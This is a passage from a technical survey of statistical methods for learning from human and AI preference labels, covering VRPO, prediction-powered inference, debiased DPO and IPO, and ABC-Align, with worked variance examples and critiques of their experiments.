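For the three-way cycle, the Nash solution gives A, B and C equally often. DRPO without a penalty would normally settle on a single response, because its objective is a weighted average of the responses' win rates. Xu and colleagues suggest extending DRPO to the Nash objective. The opponent would then change during training and no longer match the data policy, so the estimator would have to reweight both responses in each comparison. Two weights of 10 would multiply to 100, which would make the correction much noisier.

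## Using a second preference model to reduce the variance of reward learning

DRPO replaces the losses that developers normally use to learn from comparisons. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) keep those losses and add a correction. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), uses a second preference model to make the fit depend less on which pairs of responses happened to be recorded.

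### The corrected loss

The primary model is the one a developer wants to fit, and practical needs often restrict its form. A reward model must give each response a single score because PPO maximizes that score, and in DPO the policy itself must encode the rewards. The second, auxiliary model $\hat g$ only has to predict labels, so it can be more flexible. For example, it can be a larger network or one that compares two responses directly without assuming the Bradley-Terry model.

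Let $\Delta_\theta(x, y_1, y_2)$ be the primary model's reward gap between two responses. For a reward model this is the difference between two scores, and for DPO it is the difference between two scaled log-ratios, $h_\pi(x,y_1) - h_\pi(x,y_2)$. The primary model's preference probability is $p_\theta = \sigma(\Delta_\theta)$, and the usual loss for one record is

$$\ell_\theta(x,y_1,y_2,z) = -z\log p_\theta - (1-z)\log(1-p_\theta).$$

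For a pair with no human label, the auxiliary model supplies a probability for each possible label, which gives the predicted loss

$$\hat\ell_\theta(x,y_1,y_2) = \hat g\,\ell_\theta(x,y_1,y_2,1) + (1-\hat g)\,\ell_\theta(x,y_1,y_2,0).$$

VRPO minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big\{\underbrace{\ell_\theta(X_i,Y_{i,1},Y_{i,2},Z_i)}_{\text{human label}} - \underbrace{\hat\ell_\theta(X_i,Y_{i,1},Y_{i,2})}_{\text{recorded pair, predicted label}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{data}}(\cdot\mid X_i)}\big[\hat\ell_\theta(X_i,y,y')\big]}_{\text{new pairs, predicted labels}}\Big\}.$$

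The recorded and new responses are all independent draws from the data policy. For any prompt, the predicted loss therefore has the same average over recorded pairs as over new pairs, so the two added terms cancel in expectation. This holds for every $\theta$ and any auxiliary model, however inaccurate. The corrected loss therefore has the same average as the usual loss, and with enough data both lead to the same fit.

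VRPO's correction needs no importance weights because VRPO fits the primary model to the distribution of pairs the data policy generates. DRPO uses them to reweight the data policy's records to match the target policy.

Subtracting the predicted loss from the human-label loss leaves a simple expression:

$$\ell_\theta(X,Y_1,Y_2,Z) - \hat\ell_\theta(X,Y_1,Y_2) = -\,(Z-\hat g)\,\Delta_\theta(X,Y_1,Y_2).$$

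As in DRPO, a human label contributes to the training signal only through the residual $Z - \hat g$, so it has the most influence where the auxiliary model predicted it badly. The auxiliary model's predictions on new pairs supply the rest of the signal.

Minimizing this expression could also cause a large network to overfit. The usual loss is never negative, but $-(Z-\hat g)\Delta_\theta$ falls without limit as the winner's reward grows. The new pairs normally prevent this by penalizing extreme reward gaps. However, they will almost never contain the exact texts in a record, so a network able to memorize individual responses could keep lowering the loss by raising the recorded winners' rewards. Early stopping or regularization would limit the problem.

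A developer can use the corrected loss for DPO or for a reward model, and Ye and colleagues also include variants that train the policy with PPO and GRPO. The data policy doesn't change during training, so a developer can sample and label the new pairs once and store them. DRPO, by contrast, needs new responses from a policy that keeps changing.

Other methods are also abbreviated VRPO. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same full name, variance-reduced preference optimization, for a method that aligns diffusion language models. These models generate text by filling in masked words, and computing the exact probability of a response is generally intractable. The method reduces the noise in estimates of that probability, for instance by using the same random masks for the policy and the reference policy, and doesn't use a second preference model. *VRPO* (2025) is about value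 models in reinforcement learning under noisy supervision.

### Learning from pairs without human labels

Semi-supervised learning combines a labeled dataset with additional unlabeled inputs. Here each input is a prompt with two responses, and the new pairs are unlabeled because no person has compared their responses. These pairs don't show what people prefer, but they show how often the data policy produces each kind of pair.

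Pukdee and colleagues proved that when the primary model is misspecified, the Bradley-Terry fit depends on how often each pair appears in the data. A finite set of records contains some pairs too often and others too rarely, which shifts the fit. New pairs sampled from the data policy correct this imbalance.

The same three-term loss appears in prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining a few measurements with many machine predictions. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) write it as the loss on labeled data, plus the loss on unlabeled data with predicted labels, minus the loss on labeled data with predicted labels. Scientists using this method usually have to collect the unlabeled inputs, but a developer who has the data policy can generate as many as the computing budget allows.

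A developer who knows which model wrote the responses can generate enough new pairs to effectively know the distribution of responses to each prompt. Xu, Witten and Shojaie (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Semiparametrically Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning*, treat full knowledge of the input distribution as an ideal case of mainly theoretical interest, since researchers rarely have it. Preference data can come unusually close to that ideal because only the distribution of prompts remains unknown. The new pairs don't help estimate that distribution because they reuse the recorded prompts.

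In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) label unlabeled responses individually, rather than in pairs, as winners or losers according to whether their reward passes a threshold. They prove that a threshold exists that separates the two groups with high probability. Their method depends on these artificial labels being mostly right, whereas VRPO's subtracted term removes the average effect of wrong predictions, provided that the new pairs come from the true data policy.

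### How much variance the correction removes

Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, and the data policy gives each a third of the time. Their true rewards are 0, 2 and 1, and the Bradley-Terry model holds, so people prefer the medium answer to the long one 73% of the time. The primary reward model scores answers only by length, giving them 0, $\theta$ and $2\theta$.

With unlimited comparisons, the best fit is $\theta = 0.43$. People prefer the medium answer to the short one 88% of the time, which pushes $\theta$ up, but they prefer the long answer to the medium one only 27% of the time, which pushes it down. If the records happen to contain too many pairs of one kind, the estimate shifts away from 0.43.

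Under the usual loss, the estimate of $\theta$ has a large-sample variance of $3.33/n$. Disagreement among people contributes 2.83 of the 3.33, and the random mix of pairs contributes the other 0.50. If the auxiliary model gives the true preferences and new pairs are unlimited, VRPO removes the whole 0.50. This reduces the variance by 15%, about as much as collecting 18% more human labels would.

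The gain is modest because people often disagree, which makes their yes-or-no labels very noisy, and the correction can't remove that noise. If people agreed more often, with true rewards of 0, 4 and 2, the same correction would reduce the variance by 44%.

The number of new pairs also affects the variance. Ye and colleagues approximate the expectation over new pairs by sampling one pair per prompt, which adds its own noise. The table shows the effect of this noise on the original example when the auxiliary model is perfect. "Full weight" means the loss as written above. The last column multiplies both added terms by the weight that gives the lowest variance.

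| New pairs per recorded pair | Variance × $n$, full weight | Variance × $n$, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual loss) | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 3.08 |
| 4 | 2.95 | 2.93 |
| Unlimited | 2.83 | 2.83 |

With one fixed new pair per record and full weight, the correction does not reduce the variance, even with a perfect auxiliary model, because it replaces the randomness in the recorded pairs with equal randomness in the new ones. Sampling a fresh pair each time training returns to a prompt would bring the result closer to the bottom row. With a fixed sample, a weight of one half gives half of the possible reduction. This agrees with a theorem by Xu, Witten and Shojaie that the largest possible reduction is proportional to the unlabeled share of the data.

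An auxiliary model has to improve on the primary model to be useful, and a poor one can increase the variance. If $\hat g$ predicts 50% for every pair in the example, the variance rises to $3.68/n$ even with unlimited new pairs. Such a prediction still helped the doubly robust estimator of total preference, but here the comparison is with the usual loss, which already subtracts the primary model's prediction from each label.

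Angelopoulos and colleagues address this problem by estimating the best weight from the data. The loss stays unbiased for any fixed weight, and a weight near zero reduces the method to ordinary fitting when the predictions are useless. The method is guaranteed to do no worse than using labeled data alone, but only in large samples. Estimating the weight would be a sensible addition to VRPO, whose loss gives the auxiliary model full weight regardless of its quality.

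### What the theorems guarantee

In Theorems 6.1 to 6.3, Ye and colleagues analyze the fitted model and the policy trained with it. Their main result is that when the primary model is misspecified and the data policy is known, the correction reduces the variance of the reward and policy estimates, which gives a better regret bound. They treat double robustness as a secondary benefit.

The source of the variance reduction is visible in the gradient. For one record, the gradient of the usual loss is $-(Z-p_\theta)\nabla\Delta_\theta$, and the difference in it splits into two parts:

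$$Z - p_\theta = \underbrace{(Z - g^*)}_{\text{disagreement among people}} + \underbrace{(g^* - p_\theta)}_{\text{misfit of the primary model}}.$$

The reward model's misfit differs between response pairs, so its contribution to the gradient depends on which pairs were recorded. A good auxiliary model predicts this contribution, which can then be replaced with its average over the new pairs. The gradient still varies with the prompts and with disagreement among annotators.

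If the primary model is correct, $p_\theta = g^*$ at the best fit and the misfit is zero for every pair. The mix of recorded pairs then doesn't affect the large-sample variance, so the correction can't reduce it. Xu, Witten and Shojaie prove a general version of this result. They call a parameter well-specified if its true value doesn't depend on the distribution of the inputs, and show that unlabeled data cannot improve an efficient estimator of it. In the example, a reward model free to score each answer separately would recover gaps of 2 and 1 from any mix of the three kinds of pairs. VRPO could at best match the usual loss, and would be noisier if the auxiliary model were inaccurate.

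Lower variance also doesn't correct the misspecification. In the example, VRPO and the usual loss both converge to $\theta = 0.43$, which ranks the long answer above the medium one that people prefer. VRPO only gets close to this value with fewer labels. Ackermann and colleagues' reweighting changes the value that the estimate converges to, because it gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would produce.

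### Why double robustness is secondary

Suppose a developer uses a wrong estimate of the data policy, $\hat\pi_{\text{data}}$, to generate the new pairs. The two added terms no longer cancel. If the auxiliary model is correct, the human-label loss and the subtracted term have the same average, so the expected loss reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}_{X}\;\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\hat\pi_{\text{data}}}\big[\ell^*_\theta(X,y,y')\big],$$

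where $\ell^*_\theta$ is the predicted loss with the true preferences. This is the usual loss for pairs from the wrong policy. A correctly specified primary model has the same best fit for any distribution of pairs that covers the relevant responses, so it still converges to the truth. A misspecified one converges to a different fit. If the developer in the example believed that the data policy gave the short answer half the time and the others a quarter each, $\theta$ would converge to 0.57 instead of 0.43, even with a perfect auxiliary model.

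VRPO's double robustness therefore requires a correctly specified reward model, in addition to a correct data policy or auxiliary model. But if the reward model is correct, the ordinary loss is already consistent without either of the other two. Double robustness then only means that the correction preserves this consistency when the data policy or the auxiliary model is correct. If both are wrong, the correction can introduce bias.

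VRPO's guarantee is weaker than DRPO's double robustness, which doesn't require preferences to follow any scalar reward. VRPO estimates the parameters of a particular model, so its results depend on that model's form.

### Experiments

Ye and colleagues ran a controlled test on IMDb movie reviews, using correct and incorrect versions of the method's components. They also compared trained models on three other benchmarks, using GPT models to judge which response was better.

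The widest comparison used Anthropic's HH dataset, which contains human judgments of how helpful and harmless a chatbot's answers are. It tested VRPO against nine baselines, including the supervised model before preference training, at five sampling temperatures, which control how random a model's responses are. Depending on the temperature, the judge preferred VRPO's responses to DPO's 78 to 81% of the time, and to those of Dr. DPO, which reduces the influence of labels that look like mistakes, 53 to 64% of the time.

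VRPO's win rates of 80% against DPO and 58% against Dr. DPO suggest that Dr. DPO would also beat DPO easily, about 74% of the time if the judge's preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model. Dr. DPO uses no auxiliary model and generates no new pairs, so a simple change to the loss seems to give much of the improvement over DPO on this dataset. The margin over Dr. DPO is therefore the better measure of what VRPO adds.

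It is also unclear how much of that margin comes from variance reduction. The main theoretical result assumes that the data policy is known, but an outside team can only approximate it for HH because Anthropic has not released the models that wrote the responses. Training on the auxiliary model's predictions may also help by passing on what a richer model has learned about preferences. In large samples with a known data policy, this could affect only the variance, but with a finite dataset and a large network, it could also change which solution training finds.

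On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions, the judge preferred VRPO's responses to those of the starting model 93.79% of the time, compared with 90.93% for Dr. DPO. The difference is about 23 instructions, which is small compared with each method's improvement over the starting model. Both scores are also close to 100%, which leaves little room to tell strong methods apart.

The gains were smaller on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, where the data policy was misspecified. The theory predicts this, because pairs from the wrong policy don't cancel the subtracted term. But misspecification may not be the cause, since TL;DR also differs from HH in its task and labels. A more direct test would be to generate new pairs from the true data policy and from a wrong one on the same dataset.

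The use of GPT judges limits all three comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistical literature, calls human evaluation the gold standard and warns that judges can be biased. If a judge favors longer answers, for example, a method that produces them will score too well, and repeating the comparison at five temperatures won't remove that advantage.

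## Combining a few human labels with many AI labels

Developers increasingly ask a language model, instead of a person, which of two responses is better. These AI labels are cheaper than human labels, so a team can collect many more of them. But the models make systematic errors, such as favoring longer answers, the answer they see first, or text that resembles their own. Collecting more AI labels averages out random mistakes but does not remove these biases. Several methods therefore use a small set of human labels to measure the model's errors and correct a much larger set of AI labels.

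### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, consider a researcher who has $n$ cases with measured outcomes $Y_i$, a much larger number $N$ without them, and a machine-learning system $f$ that can predict the outcome of any case. They estimate the average outcome as

$$\hat\theta = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) \;-\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(X_i)-Y_i\big].$$

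The first term averages the predictions over the large set. The second is the system's average error on the cases with known outcomes. If both sets are random samples from the same population and the system learned from other data, subtracting this error makes the estimate unbiased, however bad the predictions are.

Suppose a team wants to know how often people prefer a new model's answers to an old one's. An AI judge labels 50,000 comparisons and favors the new model in 70% of them. People and the judge both label another 500, with these results:

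| | Judge prefers new | Judge prefers old |
|---|---|---|
| Person prefers new | 55% | 6% |
| Person prefers old | 14% | 25% |

On these 500 comparisons, the judge favors the new model 69% of the time and people favor it 61% of the time. Subtracting this 8-point difference from the judge's figure on the 50,000 AI labels gives a corrected estimate of 62%. Its 95% margin of error is 3.9 points, compared with 4.3 for the human labels alone. Adding the AI labels therefore reduces the margin of error about as much as collecting 22% more human labels would.

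The gain is small because the margin of error depends mainly on how much the judge's error varies across comparisons. For yes-or-no labels, the variance of this error is the disagreement rate minus the square of the average error, here $0.20 - 0.08^2 = 0.194$. The variance of the human labels is 0.238 and cannot exceed 0.25. If a judge disagrees with people much more than a quarter of the time and its errors in each direction roughly cancel out, the corrected estimate is noisier than one from the human labels alone.

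PPI++, the weighted version by Angelopoulos and colleagues, avoids this. In the example, the best weight for the AI terms is about 0.6, which reduces the margin to 3.5 points. With that weight, adding the AI labels helps as much as collecting 48% more human labels.

### The connection to the doubly robust residual

The doubly robust estimator of total preference has the same form as prediction-powered inference but multiplies each residual by an importance weight. Prediction-powered inference gives every residual the same weight, which is right when people label a random subset of the cases. The analyst then knows how the labeled cases were chosen, so the estimate is consistent whichever judge is used. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that a poor predictor may make the estimate less precise in this setting but doesn't bias it.

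*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) equates the PPI formula with the difference estimator, an older, standard tool in survey sampling that uses known facts about a whole population to improve estimates from a small sample. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) applies the method to surveys, combining AI predictions for a large list of people with the answers of the few who took the survey.

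Equal weights stop working when the choice of cases to label depends on the cases themselves. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the original method isn't doubly robust then. Suppose a judge overstates the new model's win rate by 12 points on long prompts and is accurate on short ones. If half of all prompts are long, its average error is 6 points. But if only 20% of the human-labeled prompts are long because annotators avoid them, the measured error is 2.4 points and the corrected estimate is still 3.6 points too high. Weighting the long prompts by 2.5 and the short ones by 0.625 would fix this. Those weights require a model of how people chose what to label, and the estimator is then doubly robust in the usual sense.

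### Debiased DPO

Preference data have a similar problem when the responses that people compared and those that the AI judge compared came from different models. Xia and colleagues propose two training methods for this case in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. Let $\pi_{\text{hum}}$ be the data policy for the $n$ pairs with human labels $Z_i$, and $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ the data policy for the $N$ pairs with only AI labels $\hat Z_j$. Typically, $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ is the model about to be trained, and $\pi_{\text{hum}}$ is the model that wrote the responses in an existing dataset.

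Debiased DPO (DB-DPO) takes the usual DPO loss on the AI-labeled pairs and subtracts an estimate of its bias. The judge also labels the human-labeled pairs, so each of them has two labels. If $\ell_\pi$ is the DPO loss for one pair, the corrected loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{AI}}\ell_\pi(\hat Z_j)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{hum}} w_i\big[\ell_\pi(\hat Z_i)-\ell_\pi(Z_i)\big],$$

$$w_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(Y_{i,1}\mid X_i)}{\pi_{\text{hum}}(Y_{i,1}\mid X_i)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(Y_{i,2}\mid X_i)}{\pi_{\text{hum}}(Y_{i,2}\mid X_i)}.$$

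The density ratio $w_i$ weights the human-labeled pairs so that they represent the pairs in the AI set. It has two factors, one for each response, because both responses in a human-labeled pair came from a different model than $\pi_{\text{AI}}$. If each response is 1.5 times as likely under $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ as under the model that generated it, the pair gets a weight of $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$.

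The two losses in the brackets differ only in their labels, so the correction simplifies in the same way as VRPO's:

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{hum}} w_i\,(Z_i-\hat Z_i)\big[h_\pi(X_i,Y_{i,1})-h_\pi(X_i,Y_{i,2})\big].$$

The correction is zero for pairs on which the judge and the person agree, and it pushes the policy toward the person's choice where they disagree. Like Xu and colleagues' estimator, the loss is doubly robust, meaning that it needs either an unbiased judge or correct weights, but not both. The guarantee for the trained policy also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the policy class can express the true reward.

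Xia and colleagues bound the difference in expected reward between the trained policy and the best one under the penalized objective. Let $\nu$ be the rate at which human and AI labels disagree, $v$ the complexity of the policy class and $\varepsilon$ a constant that measures coverage. Under their stronger complexity conditions, the difference is

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\left\{\sqrt{\frac vN}+\sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}+\sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert\hat w-w\rVert\right\}\right).$$

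A judge that agrees with people more often thus reduces both the number of human labels needed and the harm from wrong weights. But $\nu$ compares individual labels, so it can't be close to zero when people disagree. If 70% of people prefer a response, a judge that always chooses it disagrees with 30% of human labels. A judge that chooses it at random with 70% probability disagrees with 42% of them, although its labels are unbiased. The last term of the bound is too pessimistic for that judge, because the correction averages zero even with wrong weights.

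### Debiased IPO

Debiased IPO (DIPO) estimates total preference directly, so it doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. For each of $N$ prompts, a developer samples one response $S_j$ from the target policy and two responses $R_{j,1}$ and $R_{j,2}$ from the reference policy. The judge gives the probability $\tilde g$ that $S_j$ is better than each of the other two. The estimate is

$$\begin{aligned}\hat p_{\text{DIPO}}(\pi)={}&\frac1{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{a=1}^{2}\tilde g(X_j,S_j,R_{j,a})\\&+\frac1{2n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{hum}}\big[W(Y_{i,1},Y_{i,2})-W(Y_{i,2},Y_{i,1})\big]\,(Z_i-\hat Z_i),\end{aligned}$$

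where

$$W(y,y')=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{hum}}(y\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{hum}}(y'\mid x)}.$$

This is close to Xu and colleagues' doubly robust estimator, with an AI judge as the preference model. When the reference policy generated the human-labeled pairs, the second factor of $W$ is 1 and the weights are the same as theirs. DIPO also uses prompts without human labels.

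Xia and colleagues prove that a version of this estimator reaches the efficiency bound, the smallest possible large-sample variance, when the target and reference policies are fixed. The result covers evaluation but not the policy that training finds by maximizing the estimate. It also requires that there be far more AI-judged prompts than human labels, and that errors in the judge and the weights shrink fast enough, as in Xu and colleagues' efficiency result. A judge with a lasting bias doesn't meet the second condition.

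The efficient version replaces the judge's yes-or-no label $\hat Z_i$ with its exact probability, because a single label adds the judge's randomness to the correction. In the running example with responses A and B, human disagreement contributes $0.107/n$ to the variance. A perfect judge that draws one label per pair adds the same amount, for a total of $0.213/n$. Averaging ten labels per pair reduces the total to $0.117/n$.

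The theorem also shows that, in large samples, the AI-judged prompts reduce only the error that comes from which prompts happened to be in the human-labeled set. The noise from human disagreement is the same for DIPO as for an efficient estimator that uses only human labels. If the target policy beats the reference policy equally often on every prompt, the choice of prompts adds no error, and even an excellent judge gives no large-sample advantage.

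DIPO maximizes this estimate minus the usual KL penalty, sampling fresh responses at every training step while reusing the human-labeled pairs. The regret bound has a separate term for how far training falls short of its objective's best value. Xia and colleagues don't assume that this term goes to zero, which is sensible given Zhang and Ranganath's evidence that optimization may matter more than the choice of preference model.

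They also test a variant, DIPO+, which adds $\lambda$ times the importance-sampling estimate from the human labels alone. Both estimates have the same average, $p^*(\pi)$, so the objective becomes $(1+\lambda)\,p^*(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ on average. Its maximum is at the same policy as that of

$$p^*(\pi)-\frac{\beta}{1+\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

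Xia and colleagues warn that the default, $\lambda=1$, halves the effective KL penalty. They set $\beta=0.04$ in their experiments, so the effective penalty was 0.02 for DIPO+ and 0.04 for DIPO. A better result for DIPO+ could come from the additional use of human labels, the weaker penalty, or both.

### Tests with deliberately biased judges

The experiments used movie reviews from IMDb, summaries from TL;DR and single-turn dialogue from Anthropic's HH dataset. The language models had between 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues gave the judge a different bias in each test:

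| Dataset | Rule added to the judge | Agreement with target labels |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Choose the review listed first when the two sentiment scores are close | 63.0% |
| TL;DR | Choose the longer summary when the lengths differ by more than 4.5 words | 63.1% |
| HH | Choose the response that the judge itself finds much more probable | 67.1% |

By default, 20% of the pairs had target labels, which training is supposed to match, and the rest had AI labels. The target labels stand in for human judgment, but models supplied them in all three tests. A sentiment classifier labeled the movie reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled the summaries and dialogue.

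Xia and colleagues also had to estimate the density ratio, so they trained a classifier to tell whether a response came from the model under training or the dataset. With equal numbers of responses from each, a response that the classifier gives a 60% chance of coming from the model has an estimated ratio of $0.6/0.4=1.5$. They split the prompts in half, trained a classifier on each half, and used it to score only the other half.

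The table shows each trained model's win rate, in percent. Each model's outputs were compared with the starting model's continuations for IMDb, the dataset's reference summaries for TL;DR, and the dataset's preferred responses for HH. "Mixed" methods treat target and AI labels alike, and "all target" methods use target labels for every pair. GPT-6 Luna was not used to create the training labels.

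| Test and judge | Mixed DPO | DB-DPO | DPO, all target | Mixed IPO | DIPO | DIPO+ | IPO, all target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, classifier | 83.1 | 86.8 | 89.9 | 70.2 | 73.5 | 86.8 | 89.5 |
| TL;DR, Haiku | 71.8 | 74.6 | 81.6 | 65.6 | 69.8 | 75.8 | 78.3 |
| TL;DR, GPT | 71.9 | 74.1 | 77.2 | 67.7 | 67.0 | 72.2 | 77.2 |
| HH, Haiku | 57.0 | 59.7 | 64.5 | 58.8 | 60.6 | 62.7 | 63.6 |
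| HH, GPT | 53.8 | 55.4 | 58.9 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 57.6 | 59.1 |

DB-DPO beat mixed DPO in every row. When the judge was also the source of the target labels, DB-DPO closed between 29% and 55% of the gap to training only on target labels. The HH results are less certain because each has a margin of error of about 1.9 points. All the margins of error account only for the choice of test prompts, not for how much the results would vary if the models were retrained.

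DIPO's results are less consistent. On TL;DR, it scored 4.2 points higher than mixed IPO with Haiku as the judge, but slightly lower with GPT. More target labels didn't reliably help DIPO, although they should make the correction more accurate. As their share rose from 5% to 30%, its TL;DR win rate judged by GPT fell from 68.2% to 63.5%. Over the same range, DB-DPO's win rate judged by Haiku rose from 69.5% to 76.3%. With 10% target labels, DB-DPO reached 73.4%, higher than the 72.5% that mixed DPO reached with 30%.

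The large gains of DIPO+ over DIPO are hard to interpret because DIPO+ also has a weaker effective penalty. On TL;DR, its win rate according to Haiku rose from 69.8% at $\lambda=0$ to 72.6% at 0.5 and 75.8% at 1, then stayed at 75.7% at 1.5. Each increase in $\lambda$ also lowered the effective penalty. Training DIPO with $\beta=0.02$ would show whether the weaker penalty alone explains the gains.

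The density ratio had a small effect on summarization. Setting every ratio to 1 lowered DB-DPO's win rate, as judged by Haiku, from 74.6% to 74.0%, so the residual correction alone accounted for about four fifths of its gain over mixed DPO. Xia and colleagues clipped the ratios to between 0.8 and 1.25, which limited their effect.

The IMDb test is also easier than it seems. Two reviews sampled from the same model are equally likely to come first, so always choosing the first of two similar reviews is the same as choosing at random. This adds noise to the labels without favoring any kind of review. The rules for TL;DR and HH are better tests of the correction because they favor particular responses.

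None of the main comparisons includes a model trained on the target labels alone, and such a model might have done well. At the start of DPO training, the policy's implied preference is 50% for every pair, so the two possible labels for a pair give gradients of equal size and opposite sign. If the judge agrees with the target labels 63% of the time and its disagreements are spread evenly, the correlation between the gradients from the judge's labels and the target labels is $2(0.63)-1=0.26$. An unbiased correction with the best weight would then reduce the gradient's variance by only $0.26^2$, or 7%, relative to the target labels alone. DB-DPO gives the AI labels full weight, which would increase the variance by about half. Its advantage over mixed DPO shows that ignoring a judge's bias is harmful, but not that such a poor judge adds much to the target labels.

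Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) apply the same correction to image generators in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*. Their method, DeDPO, needs no density ratio because the human-labeled pairs are a random subset of the data. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,250 human labels and 3,750 labels from a vision-language model, which matched human labels 83% of the time. DeDPO scored 21.91 on PickScore, an automatic measure of human preference, compared with 21.71 for mixed DPO and 21.88 for training on 5,000 human labels. On a second dataset, where the AI labels matched human labels 93% of the time, the gain over mixed DPO was only 0.02. About 20 people also compared the images without knowing which model had made them. Excluding ties, they preferred DeDPO to mixed DPO 54.1% of the time overall and 57.3% of the time for visual quality, but they slightly preferred the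 model trained entirely on human labels to DeDPO.

### The cost of insisting on zero bias

All these corrections aim to remove the judge's bias completely. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, argue that this is often a mistake when human labels are scarce, because the correction adds noise that can do more harm than a small bias.

Their argument concerns the gradient used in each training step. A developer can compute three versions of it: $G_{\text{hum}}$ from the $n$ human labels, $G_{\text{AI}}$ from AI labels on the same $n$ pairs, and $G_{\text{AI}}^{\text{new}}$ from AI labels on $N$ other pairs. ABC-Align combines them with two adjustable weights:

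$$\hat G = a\,G_{\text{hum}} + (1-a-b)\,G_{\text{AI}} + b\,G_{\text{AI}}^{\text{new}}.$$

Setting $a=0$ and $b=1$ trains only on the AI labels of the new pairs. Setting $a=1$ gives the prediction-powered methods, with $b$ as the weight on the AI labels. Let $B$ be the length of the difference between the average gradients from AI labels and from human labels. The average of $\hat G$ differs from the true gradient by $(1-a)B$, so $\hat G$ is unbiased only when $a=1$ or the judge has no bias.

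Write $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ for the variances of the gradient from a single human label and a single AI label, and $C$ for their covariance on the same pair. The mean squared error is

$$(1-a)^2B^2+\frac{a^2\sigma^2+(1-a-b)^2\sigma_f^2+2a(1-a-b)C}{n}+\frac{b^2\sigma_f^2}{N}.$$

The first term is the squared bias, and the other two are noise from the two sets of pairs. With unlimited AI labels the last term disappears. For any $a$, the best choice of $b$ is then $1-a+aC/\sigma_f^2$, and substituting it leaves

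$$(1-a)^2B^2+a^2\,\frac Sn,\qquad S=\sigma^2-\frac{C^2}{\sigma_f^2}.$$

$S$ is the part of the human-label variance that the AI labels can't predict. An unbiased method must set $a=1$, so its error can't fall below $S/n$, however many AI labels it has. Minimizing over $a$ instead gives

$$a^*=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n},\qquad \text{minimum error}=a^*\,\frac Sn.$$

Suppose both gradient variances are 1, their covariance is 0.8 and there are 100 human labels. Then $S=0.36$ and the floor is 0.0036. The table compares the error of each approach for a good judge and a bad one, again with unlimited AI labels.

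| Method | Squared bias 0.001 | Squared bias 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Unbiased correction, AI labels at full weight | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| Unbiased correction, best weight | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
| AI labels only | 0.0010 | 0.1000 |
| Best combination | 0.0008 | 0.0035 |

With the good judge, $a^*$ is 0.22, and an unbiased method would need about 460 human labels to match the result. With the bad judge, $a^*$ is 0.97, and the best combination is almost the same as the unbiased one. Allowing bias therefore helps most when the judge is good and does no harm when it is bad, provided the developer knows how biased the judge is.

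That proviso is serious because only the scarce human labels can reveal the bias. Frankel and colleagues estimate the necessary quantities during training. For instance, they split the human-labeled pairs in half, compute the difference between the AI and human gradients in each half, and take the inner product of the two differences. The noise in the two halves is independent, so on average only the squared bias remains. The estimate can still be poor. If the gradient in the example were a single number, the estimate's standard deviation with 100 labels would be about 0.009, nine times the squared bias of 0.001 it should detect. In a large model, the noise is spread over many parameters and partly cancels, so the estimate can be much better.

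The comparison also changes if each training step uses fresh human labels, because noise averages out over many steps but bias doesn't. For the good judge, averaging six independent batches would make the best unbiased correction more accurate than the combination with $a=0.22$. Deliberate bias is therefore most useful when there are few human labels in total and training must reuse them. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge the lasting bias and propose a variant that subtracts a running estimate of it from each gradient. This removes the bias in the long run but requires storing another set of numbers as large as the model.

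The case for allowing bias is weaker in evaluation. A team that reports a win rate usually wants the true value to fall reliably within the margin of error, and deliberate bias shifts the estimate without widening that margin. But Frankel and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

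### Experiments with ABC-Align

Frankel and colleagues first trained reward models on a public set of 80,000 comparisons, adjusting only the final scoring layer of a three-billion-parameter model. They kept the original labels for a small share of the pairs and simulated AI labels for the rest by randomly flipping a fixed percentage of the original labels. They mainly compared ABC-Align with PP-SSL, an unbiased method introduced by Shoham and colleagues in 2025 that sets $a=1$ and adjusts the weight on the AI labels during training. With 1% original labels and 20% of the AI labels flipped, ABC-Align predicted 77% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on the original labels alone.

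Random flips favor a method that tolerates bias. They make preferences look weaker but don't change which response usually wins, so a reward model can still learn the right ranking from the flipped labels. Frankel and colleagues therefore also used other reward models as judges, with 5% original labels. The table shows accuracy on held-out preferences.

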